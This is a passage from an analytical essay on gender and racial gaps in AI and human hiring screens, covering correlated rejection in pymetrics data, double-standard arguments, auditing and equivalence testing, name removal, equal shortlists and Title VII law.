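| 10 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 50% | 52% |

When firms judge applicants independently, a woman can make up for the gap by applying to slightly more of them. If she sends 25 applications and a man sends 24, both can expect 12 passes. When every firm reaches the same verdict on an applicant, extra applications don't help her. Out of a hundred women and a hundred men, 2 more women than men are then rejected everywhere, however many firms they try.

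The contrast between 6% and 50% is exaggerated, though, because recruiters at different firms still read the same qualifications. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and pass at any firm 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass 20% of the time. Each firm still passes half of its applicants, but four separate recruiters would all reject the same person about 21% of the time, mostly because weak applicants tend to fail everywhere. The 50% figure is also an extreme, since firms that use the same language model may give it different job descriptions, prompts and cutoffs.

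### What one vendor's records show

Bommasani and colleagues measured correlated rejection in real hiring, using data from pymetrics, a vendor whose tool is not a language model. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

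The models recommended about 58% of applicants. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation. Independent decisions would have left almost nobody in that group without one. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that allows for different rejection rates at different positions, and the excess was still far too large to be chance.

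Very few of these people were assessed by the same model twice, although 42 models were used by more than one company. The correlation came mostly from different models that used the same game results. An applicant could take the tests only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline and colleagues' fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They treated résumés with the same name and personal traits as one applicant, and found about as many people rejected everywhere as independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of such people in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues had made their applicants about equally appealing, so none was weak enough to fail everywhere on merit. Real applicants differ in quality,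 and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of it. Some of the excess could therefore appear with human recruiters too.

Applying to more positions would reduce an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere, but more slowly than if the decisions were independent. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. Each would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their own through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

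The study's main disparities concern race. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% and 15%. Equal recommendation rates at these positions would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from the two groups.

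*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford's AI institute, explains how pooling results across jobs hides such gaps. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the average can look fair. Pooling can hide gender gaps in the same way, for instance if a tool favours women for nursing and men for construction.

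There was little gender gap in these records, however. Among the half of applicants who gave their gender, the models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. Only 17 positions had a significant ratio below 0.80 for women, and one did for men. A vendor can evidently serve 156 employers without producing a large gender gap, so correlated rejection and a gender gap are separate problems.

### Whether being turned down everywhere is a special wrong

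The best-known case against correlated rejection comes from Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They begin with a single employer who chooses staff by a silly rule, such as hiring only people who enjoy puns. They think this employer doesn't wrong the people it rejects, because employers have no general duty to applicants to choose efficiently. The employer would wrong them if the rule were racist or sexist, or if the employer had promised to use a different one.

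The case changes when many employers apply the same silly rule through the same software. A person who fails it then loses a large share of the jobs open to them, which can limit their whole life. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that a rule that doesn't help the employer has none. A rule that does predict good work has some justification, but it may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. The severity depends on how much of the market uses the system and how important the opportunity is.

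A penalty on women's names is wrong even at a single employer, but this argument suggests that it is worse when most employers in a field share it. Creel and Hellman propose that employers choose at random, for each decision, among several models that perform about equally well. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, both would then get some chances. But this would not reduce a gender gap that the models share. If each model's pass rate is 2 points lower for women than for men, the pass rate of a random mixture will be too.

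Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a model shuts more people out of work. The number of jobs is usually fixed. If two firms each hire one of three applicants, one person is left without a job, even if both firms rank the applicants in the same order, because one firm hires the favourite and the other hires the runner-up. Similarly, if 100 people apply to four firms with ten jobs each, the firms might interview 94 of them between them using independent screens and only 50 using a shared verdict, but in both cases they fill 40 jobs and 60 people are left without one.

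Creel would reply that 50 people never got human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an interview is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they concede it can provide practice and build confidence. They also compare the screen to a regular sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began.

The sports comparison works for qualifications that applicants can improve, but not for a name. If a model marks an applicant down because she is a woman, she was at a disadvantage before she wrote her application. The point about the number of jobs is better, and it means the table of rejections overstates how many people a shared model keeps out of work. But this point assumes that firms move down their lists when their preferred applicants accept other offers. If they don't, a shared model can leave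 several firms competing for the same people while some jobs stay empty.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared model is more likely than a mixture of models to exclude an entire group. It is more likely to do so if every available model is extremely biased against some group, because a mixture might still pass someone from each group. But if no model is that biased, sharing one guarantees that at least one member of every group passes, while a mixture of different rankings could still exclude a whole group by chance. A gap of 2 points is far short of extreme bias.

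Correlated rejection therefore justifies a stricter limit only if one model dominates the market for a kind of job and employers treat its rejections as final. A language model could dominate a market without anyone noticing, since competing vendors may build their tools on it. Separate models can also make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar data. The same reasoning would apply to a recruitment agency whose staff screened applicants for every hospital in a region, so the stricter limit would depend on the screener's market position rather than on its use of software.

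### What an employer can test and repair

An employer can rerun a model with the names changed, alter the prompt and test it again the next day, which is impossible with a recruiter. An employer with a biased recruiter may not know about the gap, or may know but have no reliable way to remove it. Those excuses are much weaker for an employer with a biased model.

Hedden and Raghavan count this as an advantage of a shared model, because hiring outcomes then depend directly on one ranking that somebody can examine. They cite Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue more generally that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect.

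A gap is also faster to fix in a model than in recruiters. If a day's work on the prompt cut a model's gap from 2 points to 0.5, 75,000 more of 5 million women would pass. Getting the same result from 10,000 recruiters with a two-day course would take 20,000 working days, if the course worked. It seems fair to expect more from the employer whose fix takes so much less work.

The objection to a stricter limit for models is that it penalises employers whose gaps can be measured. An employer that tests its model and finds a 1.5-point gap would fail a 1-point limit, while an employer whose recruiters have an unmeasured 5-point gap would face no penalty. Employers would then have reason to avoid testing their models, or to keep using recruiters because nobody can audit them well. The stricter limit could therefore leave women worse off even if the measured gaps shrank.

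Both the argument and the objection have merit, and one rule could accommodate them. It could require employers to remove any unjustified gap that they can remove at a reasonable cost, whether a recruiter or a model does the screening. Models would usually end up with smaller gaps because they are cheaper to fix, but recruiters' gaps would not be exempt where a cheap fix existed, such as hiding names. US disparate-impact law already has a similar test, under which an applicant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. For a model, that alternative may be another version of the same software.

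The rule only works if somebody looks for the fix. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative, because they couldn't see how it developed its models. The vendor is often the only party that can find out. A fix can also have side effects. After Karvonen and Marks changed one model, its overall pass rate rose, so an employer may have to adjust the cutoff too.

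### Asking for reasons

A manager, an applicant's lawyer or a judge can ask a recruiter why she rejected someone. They can compare her answer with her notes and her decisions in other cases, and the employer can discipline her. A model has no motives to question, and an employer can't discipline it. Some people conclude that employers should trust a model only if its gender gap is smaller than the gap they would accept from a recruiter.

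Zerilli and colleagues reply that people's explanations are less reliable than this argument requires. People often act on hunches and then invent reasons that they sincerely believe. Listeners are also easily satisfied. In a 1978 experiment that the paper describes, people waiting at a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if that person gave a reason, even when the reason was only that they had to make copies. A recruiter who rejects a woman for "lack of fit" may be giving a reason that is about as uninformative.

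Models' stated reasons are no better than recruiters', as Karvonen and Marks's examples showed, but an investigator can also test a model directly. If a woman wants to know whether she missed out on an interview because of her career break, an employer that has kept the model unchanged can remove the break from her résumé and run the model again. A recruiter can only guess what they would have decided without the break. On this kind of question, a model can therefore be easier to hold to account than a person.

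A more serious difference is that models aren't punished. Zerilli and colleagues argue that penalties exist because people have motives that can lead them astray, and that a machine without such motives doesn't need penalties. That is true of the model, but the vendor who sells it and the employer who saves money by using it do have such motives, so someone has to answer for the model's gap. This is a reason to decide in advance who will, but it has little bearing on how large the gap may be.

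In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that an AI system's decisions may be as explainable as a person's, but still thinks the system should meet a higher standard. Hill worries about what the unexplained part of the process might do. Human prejudice is hidden, but it is familiar and changes slowly. AI systems learn from different data, change quickly, and might discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for.

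Some of the evidence on hiring supports Hill. Few people would have predicted, for example, the gaps that opened when Karvonen and Marks added an ordinary company description to the prompt. But human bias is less uniform than Hill suggests. Some employers favor men and others favor women, and the gaps vary by industry and occupation. Hill also concedes that the difference might disappear for a kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time.

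The argument therefore applies most strongly to a new or recently changed model. An employer might reasonably require a smaller measured gap from such a model, to leave room for gaps the test missed. As the employer tests more jobs and prompts and checks real results, it has less reason to keep that margin.

### Putting a recruiter in charge of the model

Employers often answer concerns about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. If recruiters reliably corrected the model, its gender gap would matter less and a stricter limit would be unnecessary. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

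The same paper reports an experiment that casts doubt on this safeguard. This is the 528-participant experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite. It tested for racial bias and used only men's names. The participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Participants did this four times, once without advice and three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. Wilson and colleagues had simulated the recommendations so that they could control the bias.

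Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. The figures below show how often they chose more white than non-white candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
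| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. When it was severe, they resisted a little but still went along with it about 90% of the time, or about 85% for low-status jobs. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

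Participants could reasonably follow the model's advice because the four suitable candidates were about equally good, and each person saw too few cases to recognise a pattern easily. Most were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on the result. Recruiters might follow a model less if they had more time and the candidates differed more clearly. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which reviewers shortlisted candidates ranked in the bottom half 18% to 31% of the time.

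Training may help somewhat. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone associates, for example, white people with high status. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%. The overall interaction was statistically significant, but none of the follow-up comparisons between conditions was.

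A gender gap of 2 points would be much harder for a reviewer to correct than the biases in this experiment. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the model passes 50 men and 48 women, nothing about the list looks wrong. Reviewers may also never see the applicants the model rejected. The positions in the pymetrics records averaged about 2,400 applications each, far too many for anyone to read again.

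Human review is therefore a poor reason to relax the limit on a model. It also makes it less clear whether recruiters and models should have separate limits, because most firms use both to screen applicants. Suppose recruiters working alone have a 5-point gap and the model has a 2-point gap. If the recruiters follow the model in a random 90% of cases and decide the rest themselves, the combined gap is about 2.3 points. An employer who reports only the model's gap, or only the gap for recruiters working alone, hasn't measured the process that applicants go through.

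### The process the model replaces

The case for a single standard starts from the fact that an employer who rejects a model still has to screen applicants somehow. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 applications a year from women and as many from men, all equally qualified. Its recruiters pass 50% of the men and 45% of the women. A model would pass 50% of the men and 48% of the women. If the regulator allows recruiters 5 points and models only 1, the firm has to keep its recruiters:

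| Screener | Women who pass in a year | Shortfall from the men's rate | Impact ratio | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Model | 4,800 | 200 | 0.96 | No |

Under the stricter limit, 300 fewer women get an interview every year, because the limit rules out a model that would pass more women than the recruiters do. A person who cares about the women's chances, and not about whether a recruiter or a model reduces them, should prefer the model.

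The comparison can also show that the model is worse than the recruiters. If the firm's recruiters had no gap, adopting the same model would deny 200 women an interview. The average gap in recent US experiments is near zero, so a firm can't assume that its recruiters have a larger gap than the model. It has to measure their gap, and a single firm's records may be too few to give a clear answer.

A firm may also be able to refuse a model until the vendor repairs it. Suppose the vendor would cut the model's gap from 2 points to 0.5 only if the firm applied the stricter limit. While the firm waits, it keeps its recruiters, and women lose 500 passes a year. They would lose 200 a year with the current model and 50 with the repaired one. Over three years, women lose 600 passes if the firm adopts the current model at once, and fewer if it refuses and the repaired version arrives in less than a year.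 In general, refusing is better for women if the wait is shorter than a third of the period the firm is planning for. The double standard can therefore help women if it brings a quick repair, but it harms them if the vendor is slow or abandons the sale.

Zerilli and colleagues oppose double standards for AI and people in general, but think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators could then reasonably hold AI to what it can achieve. In hiring, that would mean comparing a model with the best available model as well as with human recruiters.

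Using the existing recruiters as the only standard also gives the most lenient limit to the employer with the worst record. A firm whose recruiters had a 10-point gap could meet the standard by installing a model with a 9-point gap, which would be an improvement but still indefensible. A woman whom the model rejects because of her name can accept that the recruiters were worse and still object that the employer treated her differently from a man with the same résumé.

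Comparing the model with recruiters is therefore the right way to decide whether to switch, but not whether the remaining gap is acceptable. A firm may have good reason to adopt the model with the 2-point gap and still have a duty to start reducing that gap right away.

### Whether intent makes the recruiter's gap worse

Some people would set the stricter limit for recruiters. A recruiter who rejects women because he thinks they don't belong in engineering treats them with contempt, while a model that produces the same pass rates has no attitude towards anyone. In many moral traditions, a deliberate injury is worse than an accidental one of the same size. This fits with people being less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is.

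A recruiter's intent to discriminate is a good reason to punish the recruiter, and it may also insult the applicant if she learns of it. It is a weaker reason to allow a model a larger gap. A woman rejected because of her gender misses the same interview whether a recruiter or a model rejected her, and she usually never finds out why. A limit on gaps exists mainly to prevent that loss, and an employer can dismiss a prejudiced recruiter without setting a different limit for recruiters in general.

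Much of a recruiter's gap may be unintended. Someone who wants to treat men and women alike can still read the same career break as a warning sign in a mother and as an adventure in a father. Nobody can distinguish that recruiter from one who despises women by looking at pass rates alone. A regulator who set a stricter limit for intended gaps would have to establish intent in each case, and data on 200 applicants of each sex is seldom enough to establish that a recruiter has a gap at all.

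The people who use a model can also become responsible for its gap, even though the model itself is not to blame. Before anyone tests the model, its 2-point gap may be an accident for which nobody is much to blame. Once an audit has shown the employer that the gap exists and that a different prompt would remove it, anyone who keeps the old prompt does so by choice.

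## How to set a limit for a screening model

A single limit would be too strict for some gaps and too lenient for others. The job's requirements can't justify a gap caused by women's names, but they may justify one that arises because men and women hold a required licence at different rates. A workable rule needs a separate limit for each kind of gap and a standard for how much evidence an auditor needs before passing or failing a screener.

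### A limit for each kind of gap

The gap in pass rates between paired résumés should be close to zero, because the two résumés differ only in the name. A small margin is reasonable, because no test can prove that the gap is exactly zero, and reducing it from 0.3 points to 0.1 may not be worth the effort. These reasons don't justify a large margin. A model that ignores names completely can still mark down career breaks, which is a good reason to run other tests as well.

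No fixed number suits the conditional gap, because its size depends on what counts as a qualification. The employer should have to explain whatever gap remains and show that the requirement behind it is job-related. But an employer can explain away almost any gap by adding qualifications to the list after seeing the results. To prevent this in insurance audits, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the auditor fix and document the list of legitimate factors before looking at the data, and they say this also suits hiring. If the list is too short, however, the employer has to answer for differences caused by real job requirements.

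The raw gap works best as a trigger for an inquiry. If it were used as a limit, it would penalise an employer whose advertising attracts many women who don't yet meet the requirements, and it would miss a penalty on women's names when the women who applied had better qualifications that offset it. It is still worth measuring, because it requires no judgment about who deserved to pass. Raghavan and Kim point out that biased performance records can't distort a comparison of pass rates. If managers have underrated women for years, a conditional gap that counts the managers' ratings as a qualification may be zero even though the raw gap is large.

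The strength of evidence required should also depend on the consequences of a finding. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop one kind of test for certifying a violation and another for early warning. The certification test requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the limit, and it holds the risk of a false accusation to a chosen level, such as 5%, even when the true gap is exactly at the limit. This stricter test is appropriate when a finding would lead to a fine. The early-warning test allows more false alarms near the limit to miss fewer real violations, which suits a raw gap, where the next step is only to ask the employer a question.

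Tang and colleagues' tests require the auditor to specify in advance which direction of gap is harmful, but an auditor of language models could choose the wrong one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly every model preferred women. An auditor who tested only for harm to women would have cleared nearly all of them, so a limit on the paired gap should apply in both directions.

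### Proving that a gap is small enough

Under an ordinary significance test, a screener passes unless the data show a gap, so an employer can pass by supplying too little data. Equivalence testing, which Schuirmann introduced in drug regulation in 1987, reverses the burden of proof. Huang and Hooker adapt it to audits as follows:

1. Before seeing any data, the auditor chooses a margin δ, the largest acceptable gap in either direction.
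2. The test assumes that the gap is unacceptable, |gap| ≥ δ, and looks for evidence that |gap| < δ.
3. The screener passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and +δ. It fails if the whole interval lies outside that band. If the interval crosses a boundary, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of passing a screener that should fail uses a 90% confidence interval. This is because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the band, and each test has a 5% risk of error.

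GPT-3.5-turbo's paired gap of 1.92 points, from Gao and colleagues, has a 95% interval of 1.71 to 2.13. The 90% interval is slightly narrower, at roughly 1.74 to 2.10. With either interval, the model fails a 1-point margin and passes a 3-point one, and a 2-point margin gives no verdict. Applying the same margins to the 95% intervals of all thirteen models in that study gives:

| Margin | Pass | Fail | Insufficient information |
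|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 points | 12 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary significance test flags eleven of the thirteen models, including six that pass the 1-point margin. Equivalence testing therefore avoids rejecting a model for a trivial gap just because the sample is huge. Whoever picks the margin still has to make a value judgment about which gaps are trivial, and an employer who could pick it after seeing the result would choose 3 points for GPT-3.5-turbo so that it passed.

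A 1-point margin for paired gaps seems defensible, since most of these models already meet it. But when few applicants pass, even a 1-point gap can produce a low impact ratio. Huang and Hooker's rule covers that case by requiring a company to pass on both the difference and the ratio. To protect both groups, they turn the four-fifths rule into an allowed range of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio. A regulator could choose a narrower range for a paired gap.

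It is much harder to prove that a recruiter's gap is small than to prove it for a model. A recruiter who passes half of all applicants and has no gap would need records of about 43,000 men and 43,000 women for an 80% chance of proving that the gap is within 1 percentage point. For a 3-point margin, the recruiter would need about 4,800 of each. An auditor can test a model with paired résumés, and if perhaps 5% of pairs get different answers, about 4,300 pairs are enough to prove that the gap is within 1 point. A regulator can reasonably require this proof for a model before anyone uses it. For a recruiter, the usual verdict will be "insufficient information", and the sensible response is to pool records from several recruiters or years.

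### Small gaps at several stages

Applicants usually face several decisions, and the impact ratios multiply. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and at each of four stages half of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women pass. The ratio at each stage is 0.90, which is above four-fifths, but about 63 men and 41 women pass all four stages, so the overall ratio is 0.90⁴, or 0.66. To keep the overall ratio at 0.80, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.95.

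Even if men pass at 50% and women at 48%, a ratio of 0.96, the overall ratio falls to 0.85 if the same gap recurs at four stages. It may not recur, because if the first screen holds women to a higher standard, the women who pass it will be stronger on average than the men, and a fair interviewer should then pass a larger share of them. But if the interviewer sees the model's score and counts it again, the same penalty can affect a woman twice.

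A limit should therefore cover both the whole process and each stage. If it covered only the stages, an employer whose single screen had a ratio of 0.66 could comply by splitting it into four screens, each with a ratio of 0.90. A limit on only the final result would allow a model to reject women unfairly as long as later interviews favoured the women who passed.

### What to check before a model goes into use

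Pass rates give no information about whether the model chose the right people. Raghavan and Kim propose that audits before deployment keep the comparison of pass rates and add three measures:

- predictive validity, or how accurately the model predicts the outcome it was built for, at the cutoff the employer will really use;
- differential validity, or whether it predicts that outcome equally well for men and women;
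- subgroup calibration, or whether men and women with the same score turn out to perform equally well.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply would do the job well, and a model passes half of each. The impact ratio is 1.00. But the model predicts performance well for men and no better than chance for women, so 90% of the men it passes are good workers, compared with only 50% of the women. Good women lose places to weaker women, and managers may conclude that women are worse at the job. A check of differential validity would reveal this difference in accuracy.

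Developers have to make these checks early because the training data usually include a known outcome for each person, whereas nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. This proposal suits a model trained on employees' records better than a general-purpose language model, which comes with no such data about the job. An employer using a general-purpose model would first have to collect outcomes. If those outcomes are biased ratings, all three measures can be misleading.

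They also warn against making 0.80 a training target. A developer can instruct software to find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.80. The software then makes the trade-off automatically, and the developer may never learn why women scored lower or what other models were possible. The instruction also doesn't reward raising the ratio from 0.80 to 0.95, even if doing so would barely reduce accuracy.

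Developers can also manipulate the test data. Suppose a model passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.67. If the developer adds 200 well-qualified women to the test data and the model passes 160 of them, the women's pass rate rises to 30% (360 of 1,200) and the ratio to 1.00, though the model hasn't changed. An honest developer can also get a misleading result, because a model that passes equal shares of men and women in New York may not do so in Atlanta. Raghavan and Kim therefore argue that passing an audit should not give an employer immunity from later claims. If it did, employers would have a strong reason to choose data that produce a pass.

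### What removing names achieves

Removing names is the easiest correction. If two résumés differ only in the name, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will then give both the same result. Many models favour women's names, and removing names will lower women's pass rate in those models. This may surprise an employer who expected anonymous screening to help women.

The correction does not remove any gap that comes from qualifications, career breaks or other words that reveal sex. Amazon, for example, developed a recruiting algorithm that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as Salem, Desai and Gupta recount in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022). The algorithm had learned this from past hiring, and Amazon never used it. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, models overrated candidates more often when activities and awards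 made their race or gender explicit.

An employer could delete those words too, but Salem and colleagues note that information correlated with sex may be highly predictive of performance. Years of experience are one example. The method that Peña and colleagues used to hide gender inside the model is more selective. A second program is trained to predict gender from the model's internal representation, and the screener is trained to make that prediction fail while still using experience. This requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial language model rarely has.

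Anonymous screening can also make the remaining gap impossible to measure. To find out whether men and women still pass at different rates, an employer needs to record applicants' sex separately and withhold it from the screener.

### Why an equal shortlist may not change who gets hired

Some employers go further and shortlist equal numbers of men and women. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) models this practice when men and women are equally able but more men apply. An algorithm shortlists equal numbers, and an unbiased manager then hires the people she rates highest.

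Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply and the shortlist has 20 places. The 20 highest scorers would include about 14 men and 6 women. An equal shortlist drops the four lowest-scoring of those men and adds the next four women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average than the shortlisted men. If the manager rates people exactly as the algorithm does and hires the best two, she hires the same two people she would have hired from the original shortlist. If her ratings are unrelated to the algorithm's, every shortlisted candidate has the same chance, and on average half of those hired are women. The more closely her ratings match the algorithm's, the less the equal shortlist increases the share of women hired.

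Parasurama and Ipeirotis used about 799,000 applications to eight US technology companies to measure how closely the first screen and managers' decisions agree. They trained one program to predict which applicants passed the first screen and another to predict which ones managers advanced. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.43. The researchers then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of women and men for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

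The researchers call this improvement modest, but in engineering it raises women's share of finalists by more than half. An equal shortlist changes nothing only when agreement is near-perfect, which it wasn't at these companies. The estimate assumes that managers are unbiased and don't react to the policy, which may not hold in practice. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) describes how Facebook gave recruiters bonus points for hires who increased diversity. Managers had no such incentive and rejected many of the candidates, and many recruiters went back to their usual methods.

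Agreement between the algorithm and the manager also lowers the quality of hires. For the same level of accuracy, two different opinions contain more information about a candidate than one opinion repeated. The researchers therefore recommend a screener that predicts performance well but doesn't imitate the manager. In their simulations, an algorithm that shortlists men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally led to the highest share of women among those hired, with little loss of quality. But the companies' data didn't include job performance, so the researchers generated the quality scores artificially.

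A limit on the gap in pass rates can reduce the share of women hired. This happened in one of the simulations when the algorithm was forced to pass men and women at equal rates, because women had been passing the first screen at a higher rate. A regulator who wants more women in engineering would not accept that result, though one who wants equal treatment might.

### When a correction is itself discrimination

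An employer that corrects a gap to comply with Title VII can violate it by doing so, because the law forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of sex or race. Parasurama and Ipeirotis's algorithm balances shortlists by setting a lower cutoff for women. They present balanced shortlists as a lawful alternative to hiring quotas, but the lower cutoff would be hard to defend if a court treated the model's score as an employment test.

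The main precedent on correcting a gap in pass rates is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The Court agreed that the city had to take a hard look at the exam, but held that discarding the results required a "strong basis in evidence" that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. A low ratio is not evidence of either. *Ricci* concerned race, but the same provisions of Title VII cover sex.

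A limit on the raw gap can therefore require the employer to investigate a shortlist, but not to discard it automatically. Investigation is the appropriate response to a raw gap anyway.

The Court gave employers more freedom before a test is given, writing that Title VII lets them consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Salem and colleagues argue that this covers adjusting a screening model during development. New Haven's firefighters had studied for months for their exam and had legitimate expectations about its results, while nobody studies for a résumé screen or has passed one that is still in development. Salem and colleagues cite Barocas and Selbst (2016) for the opposite view, that altering a practice to avoid disparate impact is necessarily disparate treatment.

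Whether a developer can legally narrow the gap probably depends on how it uses information about sex. A model that takes each applicant's sex as an input can score a man and a woman with the same résumé differently, and Raghavan and Kim report that fear of liability keeps developers from doing this. A developer can instead use data on sex only to compare versions of a model and choose an equally accurate one with a smaller gap, so that every applicant faces the same rule. A critic can reply that the developer still chose the model for its effect on the sexes, much as New Haven acted on the race of those who passed its promotion exam. The Justice Department gave that critic some support in its 2026 opinion, which objected to any pressure to equalise groups' results. Removing a penalty on women's names is much safer than either approach, because it stops the model from using sex at all.

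Employers can also treat candidates as tied when their scores differ by less than the measurement error, a practice known as banding. Salem and colleagues give the example of three candidates who score 82, 68 and 67 on a measure that is accurate only to within 3 points. The third may well be better than the second, so an employer with two places could hire the first candidate and choose between the other two at random. US courts have accepted banding. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court even let an employer promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. Both had cleared the minimum of 70, and sex was one of many factors considered under a plan to correct an imbalance in the workforce. Random choice within a band is legally safer because it ignores sex, but it does little to reduce a gap too large for measurement error to explain.

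An employer can rewrite a language model's prompt on any day, so it can easily go from designing a test to discarding its results. Changing the prompt for the next vacancy looks like design, but rerunning last month's applications under a new prompt and withdrawing interviews from men who had already passed looks much more like what New Haven did. An employer has the most freedom to correct a gap before anyone applies.
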